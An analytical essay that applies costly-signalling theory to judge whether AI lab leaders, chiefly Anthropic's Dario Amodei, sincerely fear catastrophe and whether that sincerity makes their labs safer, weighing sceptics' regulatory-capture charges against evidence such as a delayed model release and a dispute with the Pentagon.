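# What proven sincerity of motive does and does not establish about an AI lab's safety

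## What a costly act can reveal about an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Leaders of several of these labs say publicly that the technology could cause a global catastrophe, and they continue to build it. Some outsiders see the warnings as advertising or an attempt to shape regulation. Others believe the leaders and are reassured by their concern, while still others believe them and remain alarmed. These outsiders disagree partly about whether the leaders are sincere, meaning that they really hold the concern they profess and that it influences some of their decisions, and partly about how much sincerity matters.

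Four companies figure most in the argument. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, released ChatGPT in late 2022 and set off the current commercial competition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came out of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with a few colleagues over differences in "vision and approach", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning it hopes to succeed at the frontier with safer practices so that rivals copy them. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2025) that the company shares its safety standards partly to put pressure on other labs. Google DeepMind is the AI research arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models.

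Suppose an AI lab gives up revenue and cites safety as the reason. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the abilities and hazards of its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. An outsider can see the forgone sales, but not what the leaders want or how the act affects the chance of catastrophe. Economists and political scientists have a well-developed theory of how to infer a hidden motive from a visible sacrifice. Inferring the danger from the motive requires further premises that are not part of the theory.

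### When a price separates the sincere from the rest

The theory began with hiring. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and the applicant's word is weak evidence because every applicant has reason to claim to be productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an applicant's actions, such as getting an education, could provide that information instead.

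His example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive workers half that. Education doesn't make either kind more productive. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is worth 2, so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A less productive worker then stays out of education if 1 > 2 − y*, and a more productive worker gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer's belief then proves correct.

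At y* = 1.5, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 after paying for education and 1 without it, so only the more productive worker, who ends up with 1.25, gets educated. At y* = 0.8 both kinds of worker gain from education, and at y* = 2.5 neither does, so in both cases the employer can't tell them apart. The signal's cost therefore has to fall in the right range, and it has to be lower for people who have the quality in question. Spence called this second condition the critical assumption.

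The same reasoning applies to a lab. Holding back a product loses the same revenue whether or not the lab's leaders fear catastrophe, but those who fear it have a smaller net loss because they also reduce the risk of an outcome they dread. Both kinds of leader gain if outsiders come to believe that they care, perhaps through easier hiring or friendlier regulators. The sacrifice separates them when that gain is larger than the net loss to leaders who care but smaller than the net loss to leaders who don't. An act that meets this condition is a costly signal, which reveals a motive because someone without the motive would lose more than they gained by imitating it.

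Spence's signaling model fits AI labs imperfectly. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation, but a frontier lab deals with the same regulators, customers and recruits year after year. A lab indifferent to safety might make a visible sacrifice and later recover much of the lost revenue through the reputation it gains. Imitating a sincere lab would then cost less than the revenue lost at the time.

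In a footnote to the same article, Spence observed that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may fall with one kind of ability but not another. Giving up revenue is easier for leaders who fear catastrophe, but there is no evident reason it should be easier for leaders who have estimated the danger correctly or chosen a strategy that reduces it. Two equally frightened chief executives will give up the same revenue equally willingly, even if one has a sound theory of the risk and the other a mistaken one. An observer can learn from this that both are frightened, but not which of them is right.

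### Ways of paying

International relations scholars have studied how governments can get others to believe a threat or a promise. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's proposal in the 1950s that states could make commitments more credible by tying their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) formally models that idea alongside a second one, sinking costs. A leader sinks costs by spending resources now that he cannot recover, for example by mobilizing troops. He ties his hands by arranging to be worse off later if he breaks his word, typically because voters at home would punish him for backing down.

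In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying hands, even though having that option raises the risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model looks plausible but does not operate in every real case. That is some reason for caution in reading a lab's sacrifice as proof.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on what the sender does next. Sunk costs fall at the start, whatever the sender does next. Tied-hands costs fall later, and only if the sender reneges. These two differences allow four combinations, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall in the future, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the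 sender can offset them by making good on the threat or promise.

Real signals usually combine several of these. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe. Some installments have a weakness that sunk costs lack, because the sender may stop paying. For example, a lab that withholds a finished model loses sales every month, but it can end those losses at any time by releasing the model. Quek suggests that such installments may need to be backed by tied hands, which for a lab might mean a public rule about when it can release the model and some penalty for breaking that rule.

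Quek also ran experiments on how observers respond. High costs raised credibility under all four mechanisms. Low costs did no better than costless statements, except when the costs were reducible. The experiments measured whether observers believed a signal, not whether they were right to. Still, the results suggest that modest sacrifices by labs will persuade few people who aren't already convinced.

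### Signals from AI companies

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote mainly for governments worried about misreading one another, and gave examples of each mechanism.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct matters | Example from CSET |
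|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | At the start | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who reneges pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender can offset the price | Investment in more interpretable models |

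One of the brief's three case studies covered companies that release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the brief treated that decision as a signal through installment costs. Amodei has since said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, Tech Newsday reports. That is his own estimate, and an outsider cannot easily check what the lead would have been worth. The brief found OpenAI's signal of its commitment to safety less convincing. Researchers welcomed the document OpenAI published on the risks of its model GPT-4, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

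Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and press reports named the brief as one source of the tension between the board and Altman before the board removed him in November 2023. He returned after employees revolted. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that Altman had often cited the board's power to dismiss him as a reassurance to governments, and Murdick classed that power as a costly signal. Altman's return showed that this power constrained him less than it had appeared to, but it reveals little about whether he had been sincere in citing it.

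CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. The first point matters for Spence's condition. Forgoing a billion dollars of sales may be much more costly for a company short of cash than for one with investors waiting, so the dollar figure alone does not show how hard the act would be to imitate.

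Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, studied the same companies using evolutionary game theory, which examines how signals gain and lose meaning as senders and receivers adapt. By "beneficence signaling" she means all the ways developers convey that their technology and methods serve the public good. She doubts that anyone can tell an honest ethical commitment from a convenient one by inspection, because intentions cannot be seen, but observers can favour signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator sends such a signal because the leap requires agility, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Cost can serve the same purpose when a signal is easy to fake, and Rosenstock treats being costly and being hard to fake as the same property.

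Rosenstock also distinguishes the people who sign a statement from the company that issues it. Executives may report their intentions honestly, but their statement may still not predict what the company will do if nothing inside the firm or its market holds the company to it. A signal also loses value once labs are rewarded for sending it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If investors or officials begin to favour labs that make visible sacrifices, labs will learn to choose sacrifices for their visibility. The philosophical account of trustworthiness that she finds most promising requires a party to be both competent in the matter at hand and responsive to those who rely on it, and sincerity bears only on responsiveness.

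A costly act today may also be weak evidence of how a lab will behave later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. It identifies a "type shift" problem, that the sender's aims may change after the signal, and a "power shift" problem, that future gains may dwarf whatever the sender gives up now. An aggressive state could therefore behave well now and wait. The paper is about states, but both problems plausibly apply to labs. Executives leave, and those who stay may change their aims. If a lab expects advanced AI to bring it enormous wealth or influence, giving up a year's revenue could be worthwhile even for leaders who care nothing about the danger.

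### An invented example

The numbers that follow are made up, and serve only to show how far belief about motive can move belief about risk.

An observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that a lab's leaders care about catastrophe. Leaders who care would make a certain sacrifice 80% of the time, and leaders who do not care would make it 20% of the time, perhaps for the publicity. The lab makes the sacrifice. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance that the leaders care is now

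(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

The observer also has a view about the lab's strategy as a whole. It lowers the risk of catastrophe with probability 50% if the leaders care and 30% if they do not. Before the sacrifice, the observer's overall belief that the strategy lowers risk was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 40%. Afterwards it is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, or 46%.

Belief in the leaders' sincerity has risen by 30 points and belief in the strategy by 6. Even a signal that proved their sincerity would raise belief in the strategy only to 50%.

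The 6 points are the change in belief about motive (30 points) multiplied by the gap between how well the strategy does under caring leaders and under others (20 points). Critics who think labs sacrifice for reputation dispute the change in belief. If indifferent leaders would make the same sacrifice 60% of the time, belief in sincerity rises only to 57%, and belief in the strategy to 41%. People who accept that the leaders are sincere but still disagree about the lab dispute the gap. If the strategy succeeds 80% of the time under caring leaders and 20% under others, the original sacrifice raises belief in the strategy from 50% to 68%. Signalling theory provides no way to estimate the gap, which could also be negative if frightened leaders were more inclined to race because they trusted nobody else to arrive first.

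This reasoning assumes that once an observer knows the motive, the sacrifice provides no further information about the strategy, but that assumption is often false. Withholding a dangerous model may prevent harm, which would count in the strategy's favour whatever the motive. It may also send customers and money to a less careful competitor, which would count against the strategy. The observer therefore has to examine the act's effects even when the lab has proven its good intentions.

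### From motive to safety

The 50% in the example compresses several separate judgements. For a leader's concern to make the world safer, each of these has to hold:

1. The leaders care about catastrophic risk.
2. They judge it correctly, including which dangers are serious and which precautions work.
3. The company acts on that judgement, although investors, customers and staff have aims of their own.
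4. Rivals' responses do not cancel the gain. A competitor may copy a precaution, or may use the delay to catch up.
5. Total risk falls, after counting the danger from the lab's own models.

The last step is to assess counterfactual risk, which compares the chance of catastrophe with a given lab in the field to the chance if it had stayed out or acted differently. Even if a lab gets through the first four steps and its rivals respond well to its example, the systems it builds may add more danger than its example removes.

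An argument that infers safety from motive must meet these conditions. A lab can also become safer for other reasons, which is why the indifferent leaders in the example still had a 30% chance of lowering risk. Law, liability or nervous customers may force a company to take precautions its leaders would not have chosen.

Much of the public argument about AI labs conflates three claims that depend on different parts of this chain. The first, "they mean it," concerns only the first step, and costly acts are good evidence for it. The second is "they are safer than their rivals." Test results, security records and incident histories are more direct evidence about this than any sacrifice, and the safest of four labs may still be dangerous. The third, "the world is safer because they exist," is the hardest to support because nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had stayed out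 of the field.

The release of ChatGPT shows why comparing companies does not settle whether a lab makes the world safer. OpenAI built the original version on a model that its customers already used widely, so releasing it may have seemed to add little danger. But its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Inspecting OpenAI's own precautions would not have revealed that effect.

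Admirers of a lab tend to treat a sacrifice as proof that the lab does good, as well as that its leaders are sincere. Critics sometimes make the reverse mistake when they argue that a lab has sped up the race and conclude that its leaders must be lying about their fears. Sincere leaders can be wrong, or they can be right about the danger and still run a company that adds to it under pressure from rivals.

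## The case that safety warnings are self-interested, and the evidence against it

People who doubt AI leaders' sincerity have offered three main explanations for why a company would warn the public about its own product. The warnings may be advertising, since a system powerful enough to end humanity also sounds powerful enough to be useful to businesses. They may distract from harms that AI already causes, such as plagiarism. Or they may be a step toward regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to shut out competitors.

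### What the sceptics allege

Since 2025, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on the All-In podcast in May 2025 that Dario Amodei habitually presented legitimate concerns in their most sensational form. Sacks thought it fair to worry about widespread job losses or a superintelligent system beyond human control, but he saw no evidence for the level of alarm and suspected an agenda. By October 2025 he had described that agenda as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

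The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against the industry, especially data centres. According to The Indian Express (2026), Amodei replied on X that he had given risks and benefits about equal weight. He added that Silicon Valley was too quick to equate regulation with capture, when many people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. Sacks answered that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. The same month, Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited in line.

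In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, published by RealClearMarkets, public affairs professor Ivan Sascha Sheehan explained how safety rules could help Anthropic. Audits, licences and compliance work cost money that a rich company can spare and a new entrant may not have. Sheehan wrote in February 2026, days after Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* applied the argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and hundreds of other companies signed a letter favouring a permissive policy toward such models, and Anthropic declined to sign. Amodei has said he does not want to ban them as a category, but he is lobbying for mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means using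 an existing model to train a new one. The magazine argued that if rivals could no longer learn from Claude in this way, Anthropic might turn a modest and temporary lead into a lasting one.

When Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, Sacks replied that labs did not need Washington's permission to slow down. He also doubted that their caution was purely altruistic, because product liability and customer demand already gave them reason to be careful (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier lab while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside" (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic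 researcher who quit that month with a public warning (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). However, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving.

The distraction accusation fits Amodei badly because he keeps publicising one of the most immediate harms himself. Sheehan recalls his prediction that AI would probably eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The advertising accusation is harder to dismiss, since any warning about a model's capabilities is also a claim that it has them, which may impress buyers as well as alarm regulators.

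Regulatory capture is the sceptics' best argument, partly because it doesn't require anyone to lie. The cost of complying with a rule can protect an incumbent from competitors even if its leaders sincerely want the rule. So the fact that a rule would benefit Anthropic is weak evidence of why Amodei supports it.

Whether a safety rule would serve Anthropic's interests also depends on the rule. Sacks made his October 2025 accusation after Anthropic backed California's Senate Bill 53, which requires transparency and whistleblower protections from AI companies. Amodei responded that the bill covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. A law that burdens Anthropic and spares startups would do little to protect Anthropic from new competitors. Compulsory testing before release might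 protect it more if small developers also had to pay for it, and limits on distillation would directly help whichever company has the model most worth copying. OpenAI and Google would presumably gain from some of the same barriers, yet both signed the July letter. Anyone who thinks profit explains Anthropic's position has to explain why its largest rivals judged their own interests differently.

### Scott Alexander's reply

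The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the sceptics on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He called all of their stories "clearly false", arguing that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. He says over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and who both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI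 in 2021 to found a nonprofit working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

This is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence against Sacks, who agrees that the dangers deserve attention but objects to how large and how close Anthropic makes them sound. It also doesn't show what any chief executive believes, because one who doesn't share the fear could still repeat what academics sincerely say. But since about half the researchers in the field are worried, it would not be surprising if some of the people running its largest companies were too.

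Alexander divides the experts a little too neatly. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which at least shows that a person can lead such a company without issuing warnings.

The early statements are better evidence about the leaders themselves. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated strategy toward dangerous superintelligence with the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race in which companies would neglect it. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who pitched OpenAI's executives on a coalition of labs that might avert such a race. Hedley later told the *New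 Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

In 2014, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and said he leaned towards favouring some regulatory oversight. He later agreed to donate $10 million to AI safety, which was then a small field. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

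Amodei's statements are the strongest evidence for Alexander's case. He held the view about eight years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have begun as a plan to protect Anthropic from competition. Altman's statements are weaker evidence, partly because he made them shortly before OpenAI was founded, and partly because in the same remarks he asked for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who expects to be one of the good guys can want such rules out of both fear and ambition.

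Even a statement made with nothing to gain shows only what the speaker believed at the time. Aims can shift, as Patell and Guest warned, and Amodei has since built a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The old statements should persuade people who think the fear is a recent invention. People who accept that Amodei was frightened in 2013 but doubt that the fear still governs his decisions need evidence from recent ones.

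Alexander's remaining claim, that the plots would be dumb, gets some support from the events of 2026. Baker thought the warnings were hurting the industry. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. If the aim was a licensing scheme to keep out small competitors, the warnings have backfired badly, because they have given arguments to people who want to outlaw what the large companies are trying to build.

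This argument will convince only those who think the executives calculate well, since people do attempt foolish plots. Frightening claims could also attract investors or recruits even if they put off the public. To pass Spence's test, the warnings would have to harm a leader who is indifferent to safety more than they benefit him or her, and nobody seems to have added up either the harm or the benefit.

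### Two lists of nine

In October 2026, Amodei had to defend Anthropic's recent conduct after the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, found Anthropic's response to the criticism that followed evasive and asked what kind of company it was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that fit poorly with its professed concern about safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered on X on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz set out Calvin's list and Amodei's responses in his newsletter, thezvi.

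| Calvin's item | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| Setting up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business |
| Making deals for $500 billion of computing | Ordinary business |
| Having Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Spending massively on computing to speed up its own AI research | Ordinary business |
| Dropping unilateral commitments to slow or stop from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards | Defended as necessary flexibility |
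| Adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| Telling Congress that hacking incidents involving Claude were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, which it later walked back | Conceded that it could have handled this better |
| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed an accord with the White House | Conceded that it could have handled this better |
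| Sharing the draft bill, which would override significant parts of state law | Conceded that it could have handled this better |

Amodei added that the four items he called ordinary business predated his September call to slow the industry. Mowshowitz thinks the concessions are limited. Amodei accepted responsibility but appeared to believe that a company in Anthropic's position should expect to make some mistakes.

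The chips, the computing deals and the automated research are weak evidence of motive. Amodei argues that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier, so someone who sincerely believed in that strategy would buy as much computing as someone who only wanted profit. This is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it also means that Anthropic can't cite the same spending as evidence of good faith. In his own list, Amodei tries to identify actions that do distinguish a sincere leader from one who only wants profit.

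Amodei began with Senate Bill 53. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and cited reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. This outside reporting supports the claim that Anthropic took a political risk its rivals avoided. Amodei also says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, though this rests on his word. The company also tried to limit the political damage. In October 2025, Amodei publicly endorsed President Trump's AI Action Plan and drew attention to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Defense Department.

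Two more pieces of evidence are also public advocacy. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block model releases, which he says brought intense attacks. Anthropic also publishes long reports on the risks of its models. These take real effort, but they are about as consistent with advertising as with sincerity.

The biological safeguards are stronger evidence against the charge of self-interest. Anthropic lets its filters block a good deal of legitimate research so that they catch nearly every attempt to use Claude for a bioweapon. Amodei says biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and that competitors sometimes win customers by promising fewer restrictions. The filters drive away people Anthropic wants to serve, which is hard to explain as advertising. Fear of liability might explain it, as Sacks has argued about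 caution in general.

### The Mythos delay and the Pentagon dispute

Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Outsiders could see the restriction from April, when Anthropic announced the model, but the February date and the estimate of the lost lead come from Amodei.

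Nobody outside the company appears to have put a figure on the lost sales, but Amodei's estimate is plausible because leads at the frontier are short. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Sceptics can reply that calling a model too dangerous to release is very good advertising. But Anthropic could have made much the same claim about the model's power and sold the model at once with whatever safeguards it had. The delay is therefore fairly strong evidence that something besides near-term revenue influenced the decision. It is also among the acts on Amodei's list most closely tied to fear of what a model could do.

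The dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is easier to check because the other side spoke publicly. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which, as Sheehan observed, could cost it far more than the $200 million contract. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, indicated how far the designation might reach when he said that Boeing could use Anthropic's models to build commercial jets but not fighters, and that he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with them.

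The refusal also brought Anthropic benefits. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that admirers chalked messages of support outside its headquarters and that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute. Then a memo leaked in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. The administration was furious, and people familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the memo encouraged it to carry out its threat. Amodei apologised. Some of the danger to the company therefore came from the memo rather than the refusal. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, a federal court issued an injunction in the case that March. It is unclear how much business Anthropic finally lost.

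Anthropic still took a serious risk when it refused, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have given in. But Anthropic was defending a limit on what governments may do with AI, and many people who give no thought to human extinction also object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The episode is good evidence that Amodei will risk a great deal for something he believes in, but weaker evidence that he fears AI escaping human control.

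Anthropic's decisions about China point to yet another motive, the wish to influence which countries lead in AI. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries, and supports export controls on chips. Amodei says the refusal has cost it significant business and the export controls have caused trouble with partners it depends on. Dubach mentions a feud with the chip maker Nvidia in August 2025. These sacrifices look real, but Anthropic made them to influence the AI race between countries. The position may also have helped it in Washington, since The Decoder noted how closely Amodei's line on China followed Trump's. Anthropic also gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a substantial gift for a company of its size, but people can give away shares without fearing a catastrophe.

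Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. He doesn't think they were "nefarious schemes", but he believes that other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced the company to make several of them. A decision that a company had little choice about is weak evidence of what its leaders want, however much it cost.

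### Whose sincerity, and about what

The evidence that Amodei fears catastrophe is strong. He expressed the fear in 2013, long before it could help his company, worked on the problem at OpenAI while a senior colleague asked how to win, and has since accepted disadvantages that most rivals avoided. Each act on his list could instead be explained by liability, politics or publicity. But a sceptic who denies the fear altogether needs several of these explanations at once, and must also explain why he expressed it so early.

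Some of Anthropic's senior staff make similar statements, more bluntly than a marketing department would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes both in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and does not accuse them of pretending. He thinks they are driven by an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He argues that profit can't be the motive, because Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on the most hazardous kind of autonomous agent with almost no effect on projected revenue. That revenue estimate is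 his own guess. If it is right, it counts against the sceptics' account of the motive, but it gives the public no reason to feel safer.

There is less of this evidence about the other leaders. Musk's early statements and donation suggest he was sincere in the mid-2010s. He and Altman backed Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, but endorsing it required little sacrifice. Altman's early belief was probably real too. It is more doubtful that this belief affects his decisions, given OpenAI's reported conduct over Senate Bill 53 and Mowshowitz's remark that the company has stopped supporting export controls. Alexander adds that Amodei left OpenAI after concluding that Altman had broken promises to him about safety, though this is one side's view of a bitter quarrel. Sacks's capture charge also covers Hassabis, but Calvin and Amodei were arguing about Anthropic, so their exchange provides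 no evidence about Hassabis.

Amodei professes other motives besides fear. After Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he also said that if the labs went too slowly "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", as Mint's *World has to work together* reported. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

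A person can fear AI and still want to build it if he expects somebody to build it and trusts himself more than the likely alternatives. Amodei can give this answer to Sacks, who could not see why anyone who feared AI would run an AI company. But someone who mainly wants to be the one who builds AI, or mainly wants the profits, could use the same argument, because all three need Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

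Only some items on Amodei's list separate these motives. When Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled customers, it put its view of who should lead in AI ahead of sales. When it held back Mythos, it put caution ahead of sales and gave up some of its lead. But it stayed at the frontier throughout, and Amodei's strategy depends on staying there. These sacrifices are good evidence that fear can outweigh revenue for a few months, but much weaker evidence that it would outweigh the wish to build the technology if safety required Anthropic to fall behind its rivals.

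## The case that leaders who care make a lab safer

People who find a frightened chief executive reassuring usually think the danger from AI depends on who builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so the chance of disaster is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. He adds that other companies would build AI even if Anthropic did not, and that Anthropic's example makes them more careful.

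### Decisions that no rule covers

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't say what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and can't always prove in court what happened. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it matters who has the right to decide in the situations a contract doesn't cover, and that owning something largely means having that right. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny later applied the idea to private prisons. A contractor who keeps whatever he saves has a strong reason to spend less on things the contract can't specify, such as the quality of the guards. A contractor who cared about the prisoners would presumably cut less.

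Promises about AI safety can't cover every situation. Suppose a lab has promised not to release any model that completes 20% or more of the tasks in a test of bioweapons knowledge. The night before a release, the model scores 17%, and an engineer notices that the testing software crashed on some of the hardest tasks and counted them as failures. Repeating the test would take two weeks. The promise permits the release, so a chief executive who wanted only to keep the promise could approve it. One who was afraid of the model would probably wait for the new test. Outsiders would later read that the model had scored below the threshold and would have no reason to ask about the crashes.

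Real thresholds can be just as hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sincere leaders evidently don't always choose the most cautious reading of a doubtful case.

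Laws have gaps too. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He thought a detailed law written then might well impose pointless paperwork and miss the main risks. He now believes the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. In his November essay he added that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz quotes with approval on thezvi. So Amodei relies on the developer's good intentions only for what rules and inspectors can't cover.

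Outside checks are still limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A leader who feared a race would have reason to redact them, and so would one who wanted to protect trade secrets. The public therefore has to rely on Anthropic's motives without knowing which of them led to the redactions.

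### If others will build it anyway

A careful company could avoid these hard decisions by not building frontier AI. Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In his review on thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei ruled out doing much to stop others by saying flatly that they will go ahead regardless.

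Others would probably go ahead, since several companies are already at or near the frontier. Even so, a careful lab may increase the danger if it only adds to their number, though it reduces the danger if it replaces a careless one.

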